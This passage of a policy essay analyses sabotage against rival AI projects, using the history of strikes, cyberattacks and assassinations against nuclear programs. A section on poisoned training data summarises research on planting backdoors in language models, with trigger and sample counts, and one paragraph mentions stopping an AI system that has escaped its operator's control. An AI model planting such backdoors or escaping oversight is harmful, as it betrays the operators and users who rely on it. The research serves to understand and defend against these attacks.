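The service flags about 21 programs, and the chance that a flagged program is dangerous is 1.6 divided by 21.4, or about 7.5 percent. That is well below the 20 percent that justified an attack in the earlier example with a loss of 100. A leader who heard that the service catches 80 percent of dangerous programs might easily assume that a flagged program was 80 percent likely to be dangerous. If the state attacked every flagged program, it would hit about 20 harmless laboratories and still have a 36 percent chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous ones.

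The same intelligence service would do much better against frontier general projects because there are fewer of them. With 20 candidates, 2 of them dangerous, it would flag on average 1.6 dangerous programs and 1.8 harmless ones, so 47 percent of flagged programs would be dangerous. If analysts instead searched a huge set of tenders and found 2,000 candidates, still with only 2 dangerous, the figure would fall to 0.8 percent.

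A second review would reduce false alarms. If another team reviewed the 21 flagged programs with the same accuracy, using independent evidence, about three would remain flagged, each with a 39 percent chance of being dangerous. But the two reviews together would catch only 64 percent of dangerous programs, down from 80 percent with one.

The two teams' evidence would rarely be independent, though. Both would suspect a secretive laboratory that buys unusual sensors, even if its secret work is on making its own country's submarines quieter. A navy could also deliberately hide its dangerous project. If that halved the chance of detection, the share of flagged programs that are dangerous would fall from 7.5 percent to about 4 percent.

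Given these figures, it makes sense to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. A human source inside the laboratory might cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent or less. At 1 percent, with the original 200 programs, about 45 percent of flagged programs would be dangerous. But no service can expect to have a source in every laboratory that concerns it.

### What inspectors could confirm

Inspections could correct some of these mistakes, if the two sides agreed on how many to allow. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The United States was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The talks failed to produce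 a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

Inspectors of narrow AI would be worse off than the nuclear test inspectors of 1963, because a small training run produces no seismic signal. Without some other clue, they would be choosing sites almost at random. If a country had 500 laboratories and server rooms that could house a submarine-detection AI, seven random visits would have a 1.4 percent chance of including the right one. To have a 90 percent chance, inspectors would need to visit 450.

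Daley considers a more promising arrangement for frontier AI, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Operators of large computing clusters would keep records that are difficult to falsify, and the chips might use cryptography to confirm what they had been used for without revealing the details. He thinks this could work only if both countries valued a warning more than surprise. For narrow tools, the arrangement has the same weakness as the American reporting rule, since a threshold high enough to be practical would miss projects as small as AlphaFold 2.

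At a laboratory that the rival has declared, inspectors could count the chips, check the records of what had run on them and see whether the computers received data from sensors at sea. They could also test a particular version of the software. But to find out whether it could detect their own country's submarines, they would have to bring recordings of those submarines, which are what the rival needs to improve the software. Recordings of other vessels would be safer to bring but would not show whether the software could detect the submarines.

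The inspectors still could not show that no better version existed. The laboratory might give them a weaker one and keep a copy of the real software on a drive in someone's desk. Even if the navy had abandoned the project, it could start again from the same data after the inspectors went home. Software can be stored almost anywhere, and inspectors would have to rule out every possible location to prove that a country has no submarine finder.

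More access would reduce the uncertainty, but Daley warns that each additional measure may expose valuable information. Better AI increases this risk because, while it helps inspectors detect cheating, it also helps them deduce secrets from records that once seemed harmless.

It may be easier to limit the physical equipment used with the software than the software itself. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections because warships looked so different from merchant ships that each country could rely on its own intelligence. Large arrays of underwater sensors are also fairly easy to notice, so two navies could agree to keep them out of certain waters without opening any laboratories to inspectors. But scientists use underwater sensors too, so the navies would have to agree on which ones to allow.

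For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe also suggest restricting what states do instead of what they have. For example, a rule could ban following missile submarines in peacetime. The drawback of this approach is that a state can respond only after its rival has misbehaved, and a submarine crew may not know that anyone is following it. For hacking tools, a rule about behavior may be the only kind a state could check, since it can sometimes detect an intrusion into its power grid but has little hope of finding the office where someone adapted the model.

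Inspections are most useful for clearing a particular suspect. If a flagged laboratory has a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous and inspectors recognize 90 percent of dangerous projects, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 0.8 percent. A wrongly accused government would therefore have good reason to let inspectors in. But clearing every flagged laboratory would not rule out a dangerous project among the 179 unflagged programs. Daley expects domestic opponents of an agreement to use this remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

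## How well past sabotage stopped weapons programs

Even a state that attacked the right laboratory might only delay its work. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear programs, which foreign governments have attacked since the Second World War with methods ranging from commando raids to a computer worm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and the newest evidence also comes from Iran.

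### Attacks since 1941

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, two political scientists, began studying strikes on other countries' nuclear facilities after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. They collected every known strike since 1941, along with the cases in which a government seriously considered one but held back. They needed the second group to study what distinguishes governments that attack from those that do not.

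Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied when states attack nuclear programs, using the cases up to 2000. They found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to strike when they believed the other government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, add that attackers had usually fought the target before. By 2012, all but two attacks had come during a war, and Israel carried out both peacetime attacks.

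The finding about retaliation is a poor guide to what the United States and China would do, because the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann writes that governments have also considered striking nuclear-armed rivals. The Soviet Union thought about attacking Chinese facilities in 1969 but did not. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. Fuhrmann also thinks the losses expected from retaliation helped keep the United States from bombing North Korean facilities in 1994, so retaliation can matter in individual cases even if it makes little difference on average.

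In a companion study, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the targets' programs only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, American aircraft left some Iraqi nuclear facilities untouched because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

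The attacks that caused useful delays came long before the target was close to a bomb, when they are hardest to justify legally. This problem is worse for narrow AI projects, because their early stages are hard to tell from ordinary research.

Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and the attackers chose the targets. India repeatedly considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but decided against it each time. If governments tend to avoid the hardest targets, the average program would be harder to stop than the ones they attacked.

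Disabling even one vital facility can take several attempts. During the Second World War, Germany's nuclear program depended on heavy water from one plant in occupied Norway. A British commando raid in 1942 failed, and an air raid with hundreds of bombs in November 1943 set production back only a few months. When the Germans tried to move the heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

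### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel's 1981 air raid destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that many people regarded as the center of an Iraqi weapons program. France then refused to give Iraq's nuclear program further help. The attack succeeded if its aim was to keep Iraq from using that reactor.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found more mixed results. She concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted the work a decade later.

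The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her evidence and says Iraq's program had been "basically drifting" before the raid. The reactor was poorly suited to weapons work. Iraqi officials seem to have wanted it mainly for experience they could use later if they acquired a better reactor free of international monitoring.

A raid can therefore delay a program while making the government more determined to finish it. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the raid Iraq had a 20 percent chance of seriously trying to build a bomb, and would have needed eight years to do it. If the raid raised the chance to 90 percent but lengthened the work to 12 years, Israel would be safer from the eighth year to the twelfth and in much greater danger after that. Nobody can know the real figures, because they depend on whether Saddam Hussein would have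 started a weapons program without the raid.

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor had not yet started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about the site. It is not known to have begun another reactor. Few foreign leaders criticized the attack.

Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, so concentration cannot explain why they reacted differently. Braut-Hegghammer suggests a partial explanation in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A country with very little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may have trouble finding a supplier. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner, and has officials and scientists who want to recover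 what they lost. Countries in between might or might not rebuild. She offers this as a hypothesis, and Syria supports it only weakly, because the civil war that began there in 2011 would have made a new reactor very difficult to build whatever Israel had done.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case of sabotage by software. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created the worm, which attacked Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the plant regularly, so outsiders had unusually good data on what happened there.

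The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), a Washington research group, inferred from those data that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of the most it had ever installed at the plant. PBS (2011) put the centrifuges' normal failure rate at about 10 percent a year, which would be 900 out of 9,000. If Stuxnet broke all 1,000, it did about as much damage as a year of ordinary use. Some of the 1,000 may have failed for other reasons.

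The plant also had spare capacity, since only about 60 percent of the installed centrifuges were enriching uranium. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that average monthly output had since risen to about 150 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce that much, a disproportionate increase over the previous year. Each produced about 26 grams a month. At that rate, losing 1,000 working centrifuges for a year would reduce output by about 300 kilograms, or two months of production. The loss could have been smaller if Iran replaced broken machines with idle ones, or larger if the operators ran the surviving machines more cautiously.

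Experts disagree about what Stuxnet achieved. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), Albright and his colleagues called its effect significant and thought it had "rattled the Iranians", although they agreed that Iran had kept adding to its uranium stock. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), judged that the worm had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), considered the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought Iran might even have benefited. One reason, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), is that the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have found.

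Barzashka's doubts about the damage are better supported than her suggestion that Iran gained. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms, but it would have grown without any attack as long as the plant kept running. The growth is therefore weak evidence for the Cato Institute's view that cyberattacks spurred Iran on. In November 2013, Iran signed an interim deal with the United States and other powers to freeze parts of its program temporarily. It is unclear whether sabotage made Iran more willing to sign.

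Lindsay also concluded that cyberattacks of this kind are so complex that they mostly help strong states against weaker ones. A Belfer Center policy brief reports that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Both judgments predate AI that could break into a test network for $168, so such an operation may now cost much less. The attackers would still have needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and cheaper hacking would not have stopped Iran from replacing the centrifuges.

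### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Over 12 days in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). President Trump said they had "obliterated" the program. On February 28, 2026, the United States went to war with Iran, and Trump said one of the main reasons was to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon.

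Nobody seriously disputes that the strikes damaged Iran's nuclear plants. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council on October 27 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facilities, according to WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). This is a better result for the attackers than Fuhrmann and Kreps expected in 2012, when they wrote that Iran had the skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly. But Iran had little reason to repair plants that the United States would probably bomb again, so the lack of repairs does not show that Iran has lost the ability to rebuild.

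Most of the disagreement is about what survived. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Going from 60 percent to the 90 percent that weapons need is a short technical step. The IAEA has not been able to check the stock since the bombing. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms are still buried at Isfahan. Up to 80 more may be at the Fordo enrichment plant, and the rest is probably at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranian personnel can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

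Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran expert at the European Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the capability is "largely still there". Trump's claim is much more accurate for the enrichment plants than for the uranium. A full assessment of the program would also have to count Iranian scientists' expertise and any facilities that foreigners have not found. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argues that military action alone can't permanently eliminate Iran's nuclear capabilities.

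Iran may also have an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of all the bombed sites, and in the most recent quarter they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Grossi's finding that Iran has rebuilt nothing therefore depends on what his agency can observe from outside and covers only the damaged facilities.

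The strikes may also have given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb, as the Osirak raid did in Iraq. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) raised this possibility in September, shortly after a report drew attention to another suspected site, Pickaxe Mountain. There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. In July, American intelligence analysts thought continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

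Iran is also a discouraging example of deterrence. American and Israeli leaders hinted at or openly threatened an attack for well over a decade, but Iran kept building enrichment plants. The threats may have helped keep it from going on to build a weapon, though Iran says it never wanted one.

Heavy, repeated bombing has so far kept three known plants out of operation for nearly a year and a half. That is a considerable success compared with earlier attacks, but it took a war against a country without nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so a state that bombed either country's AI program would have to expect far greater harm to itself.

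### Large data centers

A frontier AI project resembles an enrichment program in some ways. It needs tens of thousands of scarce machines at large sites that rivals can find, and replacements may be slow to arrive. Foreign suppliers could also refuse to provide them, as France did with Iraq. A refusal would hurt a country that imports its advanced chips much more than one that makes its own.

Spare capacity would help an AI company as it helped Iran. Suppose a company is training a model at five equal sites and has 50 days of work left when an attack destroys one of them. If it can spread the work over the other four, it will need 62.5 days, plus the time to redo any unsaved work. If all its chips had been at the destroyed site, training would stop until it found replacements. Sabotage comes closest to preventing a project from succeeding when the project depends on a single site that would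 take years to replace.

A government could also try to stop a data center by cutting off its electricity rather than destroying it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that the US government could not do this quickly within the law to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Part of the problem is on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues rank cutting grid power last among six ways to stop such a system because it is the least precise and the most costly.

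The legal obstacles to cutting power under American domestic authority would not apply to a foreign saboteur, but data centers' backup power would still be an obstacle. Two cases are too few to show how long data centers can run without the grid. Generators eventually need more fuel, so a long enough outage would probably stop most sites. Even then, the developer could resume training from the last saved version when the power returned, so a three-day stoppage would delay training by little more than three days.

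The comparison with enrichment plants no longer works well once training is finished. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, less visible and more numerous. To stop the model, a saboteur might have to find many ordinary data centers instead of one huge one.

### Copies and small projects

A finished AI model resembles Iran's enriched uranium more than the country's enrichment plants, because it is small and easy to move and no longer depends on the equipment that produced it. Most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and a model fits on a few drives.

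Unlike uranium, an AI model can be copied and kept in several places. If Iran divides its uranium equally among four sites and an enemy destroys three of them, it loses three-quarters of the stock. A navy that loses three of the four copies of its submarine-finding model can replace them from the fourth. The attacker has to destroy every copy, as it would every submarine in a fleet, and a 90 percent chance of destroying each copy gives only a 66 percent chance of destroying all four. An attack on the computers therefore sets a project back much more before training has produced a useful model than after.

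Even an early attack may cause little delay to a small project. AlphaFold 2 was trained on 64 chips in 11 days. If an attack had destroyed the chips but not the data, the developer could have repeated the training on rented chips.

The time needed to rebuild largely determines how much an attack achieves. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, a saboteur wrecks it halfway through, and backups preserve everything done so far. If rebuilding takes two months, the project finishes after 26 months. If it takes five years, as a reactor might, the project finishes after seven years. To cause the same five-year delay when rebuilding takes two months, the saboteur would have to find and wreck the project 30 times.

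Some narrow projects also depend on equipment that is hard to replace. An AI system for finding submarines might be useless without data from a network of underwater sensors, which takes years to build. Losing part of that network could set a navy back much longer than losing the computers. A hacking tool adapted from a general model has no comparable weak point, because it can run on almost any suitable computer.

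Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis suggests that the United States and China would be among the countries most likely to rebuild, because both have mastered the technology and have many people who could restart a project. Attacking a submarine finder, like publicly warning against building one, would also suggest to the rival that the idea could work. The rival could then start a larger project in secret, as Iraq did after 1981, but would need far less space to hide it.

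## Attacking researchers, data and software instead of hardware

Destroying a small project's computers gains little time, so a saboteur might instead target something the rival can't rent or buy. An AI that finds submarines may need only a few racks of servers, but it needs people who understand both sonar and machine learning. They have to train it on recordings of foreign submarines, which can take years to collect, and write software to fit the navy's sensors.

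The table compares these inputs with chips. The entries are inferences from how such projects work.

| Input | How fast a rival can replace it | How visible an attack is | Harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Over years, if few people know the work | Obvious if the attacker kills them, less so if it hires them away | Deaths of researchers, relatives and neighbors; none from hiring |
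| Military recordings | At once from a copy, over years without one | Obvious if the attacker destroys them, hidden if it alters them | Little, unless scientists use them too |
| Software and trained models | Quickly, from a clean copy | Obvious if the attacker deletes them, hidden if it alters them | Little in the laboratory, possibly severe if the system fails in use |
| Chips | Within weeks for a small project | Obvious | Depends on who else uses the building |

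### Killing scientists

The closest precedent for attacking a project's staff comes from Iran. Between January 2010 and November 2020, attackers killed five Iranians described as nuclear scientists, according to a timeline by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). They included a supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence considered the father of Iran's secret weapons program. Iran usually blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. After gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in 2011, an Iranian minister said Rezaeinejad had nothing to do with the nuclear program, while a former UN inspector alleged that he was working on switches for a warhead.

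In June 2025 Israel openly killed nine scientists in the first wave of its 12-day war with Iran. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025) gives a total of at least 14 by the end of the war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts 19, but the institute could not connect eight of them to the weapons program. One of the eight was a prominent AI expert, who may have died only because of an explosion in a neighboring building.

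The campaign widened in the 2026 war. *US and Israel are determined to wipe out Iran's nuclear expertise*, by Salem and Shalev, cites an Israeli security source who said the targets included libraries, archives and the people who could replace the dead. The victims that spring included Mohammad Reza Kia, a little-known nuclear engineer who had published a few research papers.

William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, judged in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012) that killing scientists might delay a nuclear program but would not halt it. He thought secrecy would let the attacker deny involvement, but the attacker would still risk retaliation, worse prospects for diplomacy and more trouble for inspectors.

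Iran's response to Fakhrizadeh's death fits this forecast. According to *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026), Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring higher enrichment, more advanced centrifuges and, if sanctions relief did not come, less international monitoring. The killing was probably not the only cause, because Iran had been in a dispute over sanctions since the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018.

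Estimates of the delay vary by source. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said the 2025 killings had set Iran back by "quite a number of years". Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, thought less qualified substitutes would "get the job done eventually". In April 2026, after many more deaths and several weeks of renewed bombing, the political scientist Nicole Grajewski estimated that Iran could still build a simple weapon within one to two years of the war's end. Her estimate is a judgment about Iran's capability, but she has less reason than an Israeli official to exaggerate the attacks' success.

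The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the 2025 losses will be harder to replace than earlier ones. The 11 scientists Israel named were 60 years old on average, and because the program was secret, only a few people may have known its latest work. This seems plausible, and it would apply to a secret AI laboratory too. But when Iran scaled back its weapons program in 2003, senior scientists told their colleagues to document all their work, partly so that it could continue. Israel destroyed one copy of the resulting archive in 2025, but outsiders cannot be sure that no other copies remain.

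During the 2025 war, Israel also tried to frighten off recruits by warning a much larger group of scientists over social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. Zarka expected people to "think twice" about joining a future program. An Iranian official replied that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, and in October 2026 the state broadcaster Press TV honored the dead scientists as martyrs in *National Elites Day* (2026). We don't know from this how many scientists have turned down the work.

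The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed weapons scientists. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, they conclude that such attacks are unlikely to destroy a program and may make a government want the weapon more. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad, saw signs of this in Iran. In ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026), she said the dominant voices there now call nuclear weapons a necessity. The bombing may have contributed to that view as much as the killings did.

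A small AI team might be more fragile than Iran's large program. Suppose six specialists need another 24 months to finish a submarine finder, and an attack kills two of them. If the others work at half speed for a year while they train replacements, the project finishes six months late. If the attack kills all six and newcomers need three years to learn the work, the delay is three years. Good documentation would shorten that delay, and software records a team's methods more completely than most laboratory equipment does, but a sonar analyst's skill at recognizing odd sounds is harder to write down.

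### Law and morality

Killing researchers could be wrong even if it worked. In war, a state may attack members of an enemy's armed forces, including uniformed scientists. Civilians are protected unless they "take a direct part in hostilities", and only for as long as they do. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, applies this rule to weapons scientists in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions:

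- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly.
- It is designed to do so in support of one side and against the other.

The Red Cross thinks weapons research normally fails the second condition, because too many steps separate a laboratory from the battlefield. Some of the experts it consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear scientists in the Second World War. Schmitt, one of those experts, would ask how vital a person's work is to the fighting. On public evidence, he leaned toward considering the 2025 attacks lawful, but he stressed that he lacked the facts to decide.

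Even Schmitt's view gives little support to preventive sabotage, because it assumes that a war is under way. In peacetime there are no hostilities for a civilian to join, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. Schmitt also requires that the research be meant to produce a weapon, so a marine biologist would not become a target if a navy adopted her program for tracking fish.

The moral case for killing weapons scientists rests on their responsibility for the weapons they build. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, called the Iranian scientists legitimate targets because they were helping a government that wanted to eliminate Israel. He added that the leaders of Nazi Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the scientists of the Manhattan Project, but that doesn't show such killings are right. His first argument is stronger because someone who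 knowingly builds a weapon for an aggressor shares some blame for its use.

How much blame a scientist deserves depends on what she knows and what she is free to refuse. Hecker and Milani point out in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iran's nuclear scientists have also faced intimidation and prison from their own government. Schmitt thinks a scientist who works under duress can still be a lawful target, but it is hard to say that such a person deserves to die. A sonar researcher may also believe that her work protects her own country's submarines, and she has no say in whether her government attacks anyone.

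Killing specialists also makes intelligence errors permanent. In the earlier example, a fairly good intelligence service flagged about 21 programs, of which 1.6 on average were dangerous. If the state killed five specialists in each, about 107 people would die, and about 99 of them would have been doing harmless work. In 1944 American intelligence sent the agent Moe Berg to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich, with orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to an atomic bomb. Berg decided not to shoot, and Germany turned out to be far from building one.

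The list of targets can also keep growing. After the 2025 killings, Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, asked whether physics students would be next. The 2026 campaign against junior researchers and potential replacements suggests that his question was reasonable. Attacks on researchers also harm science. Physics World notes that two of the early victims represented Iran at SESAME, the only scientific project in the Middle East on which Iran and Israel work together.

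Tobey expected leaders to set such objections aside if they thought their country's survival was at stake. He may be right, but most narrow AI projects come nowhere near threatening a country's survival, and in those cases the objections should be decisive.

### Hiring researchers away

A state can also take specialists from a rival by offering them better jobs. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists faced unemployment, and American officials feared that some would sell their skills. Agahi describes how the United States and its partners funded civilian research to give these scientists peaceful work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992, was part of this effort. Ball and Gerber later surveyed Russian weapons scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* and found that those with Western grants were less willing to consider working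 for rogue states. Survey answers may not match what the scientists would do, and those who win grants may have better prospects anyway.

Soviet scientists were easier to recruit because they had lost their pay and their government's protection. A sonar expert in the Chinese navy probably has a secure job and may not be allowed to travel. Recruitment should work better on people who have not yet joined a secret program, such as graduate students in underwater acoustics. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making immigration easier for AI scientists, though they present this as a way to strengthen the economy, not to weaken rivals.

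Immigration is slow and exposes the host country to spies, but it kills nobody, and a host country that guesses wrong loses only a salary. A specialist who leaves a rival's laboratory may also be able to explain what it is building, which would help correct the false alarms that make sabotage so risky. The rival could respond by paying its own experts more, which would be a far milder form of competition than killing experts.

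### Poisoned training data

Recordings are easy to copy, so destroying one set achieves little if the rival has another. An attacker could instead alter them through data poisoning, which means adding misleading examples to a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so larger models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for data science and AI. They trained 72 language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable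 numbers inside a model). Larger models got more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. These documents planted a fault that made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase.

The fault appeared at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Gibberish is an easy fault to teach, though, and the models were small by current standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a finished product.

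Work in 2026 filled in some of these gaps:

- **More complex faults.** In *SilentCall* (2026), the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but a more complex behavior never took hold with fewer than 750. Near that boundary, success depended on random differences between training runs.
- **Later training.** Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that faults planted in small models could survive later training on clean data.
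- **Dilution.** *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples with little effect alone can create a backdoor once developers add clean ones. A developer who tests a suspect batch by itself may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

Developers have defenses at each stage. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for removing suspicious examples before training, limiting their influence during training, and testing or repairing the finished model.

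These results may have little bearing on an AI that finds submarines. The language models learned from the kind of text companies collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. A navy's recordings come from its own sensors and are probably stored on guarded networks, so a saboteur would first need access. Analysts can also check a doubtful recording against logs of where and when each sensor was operating.

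The navy's collection may also be small enough to check by hand. If it holds 5,000 recordings of five minutes each, one analyst could listen to everything in about ten working weeks. In a collection that size, 250 false recordings would make up 5 percent, a much larger share than in the language model study. A system that classifies sounds learns differently from one that predicts text, so it might need more or fewer poisoned examples. The same uncertainties apply to radar data.

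A hacking tool adapted from a general model is more exposed to data poisoning, because the general model was trained on public text. But a state that poisoned that text would have little control over who else used it. The same documents could end up in the training data for models that hospitals rely on, or for the saboteur's own models.

The opposing navy can exploit the rival's need for data more safely by keeping its submarines away from foreign sensors and varying how they sound, so that the rival gets fewer and less useful recordings. This is safer because it doesn't require anyone to enter a laboratory or corrupt software that might cause harm later.

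### Corrupted software

If a saboteur deletes a program, the developers can restore it from a backup. Corrupting the program can do longer-lasting damage, because the backups may be corrupt too. Suppose a laboratory saves its work every month and keeps each copy for a year. If it discovers the corruption after three months, it can restore a clean copy and lose at most about four months of work, since the last clean copy may have been made up to a month before the corruption. After 18 months, every copy it still has may be corrupt. The laboratory could then recover from an older copy kept offline, but extra copies of the current version would contain the same fault.

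Testing catches common faults more easily than rare ones. Suppose a submarine-detection system normally finds the submarine in about 180 of 200 test recordings. If corruption cut that to about 160, the navy would almost certainly notice. A fault that affects one recording in 1,000 has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in the test, but it would also seldom protect a submarine. To be both hidden and useful, the corruption would have to stay dormant in tests and take effect in war, and the saboteur would have to predict how the rival will retrain the system in the meantime.

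Security makes this harder still. Barnett and Scher observe that a standoff based on sabotage requires projects to be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists and criminals, but not secure enough to keep out rival states. That intermediate level of security may not exist for a small military laboratory on an isolated network. It does exist for a hacking tool in a commercial data center, but a weakness that saboteurs can exploit may also allow thieves to steal the tool.

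### Secrecy and deterrence

Covert sabotage is hard to combine with MAIM's openly explained escalation ladder, and hidden corruption is the hardest case because it works best while the rival is unaware of it.

In the running example, the submarine finder is worth 100 and costs 20. Suppose secret corruption cuts its chance of success from 60 percent to 10. The project is no longer worth its cost, but the rival still believes the chance is 60 percent and carries on. The corruption may have protected the saboteur's submarines without deterring the rival.

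If the saboteur announced what it did, the rival would look for the fault, repair the software and close the route the saboteur used. The announcement might make the rival more cautious about its next project, but the saboteur would lose the benefit of this operation.

A vaguer warning, that some of the rival's military software is compromised, would reveal less, but the rival would have to believe it. In the example, the rival gives up only if it thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that its submarine finder is corrupt. At 50 percent, it still expects a gain of 35 for a cost of 20. Any state could issue such a warning without having corrupted anything, so the rival would have reason to doubt it, and each test that found nothing wrong would add to the doubt. An unexplained failure might make the warning more believable, though the rival could also blame its own engineers.

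Killing scientists avoids this problem because a bombing is obviously an attack and not a programming error. In 2025, Israel publicly warned Iranian scientists exactly what would lead to an attack. But this openness also let Iran's government blame Israel and honor the dead scientists as martyrs.

### Malfunction in a crisis

Hidden corruption is most dangerous when leaders trust the system in a crisis. In the earlier example, an attacker valued disarming its rival at 50 and suffering retaliation at −1,000, so it would attack only if its chance of complete success was above about 95 percent. Suppose tests of the submarine finder indicate a 97 percent chance. The expected value of attacking then appears to be about 18, and the leaders may order an attack. If secret corruption has cut the true chance to 50 percent, the real expected value is −475. The attacker would have stayed at peace if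 it had known about the fault, so the sabotage has saved some of the victim's submarines without preventing the war.

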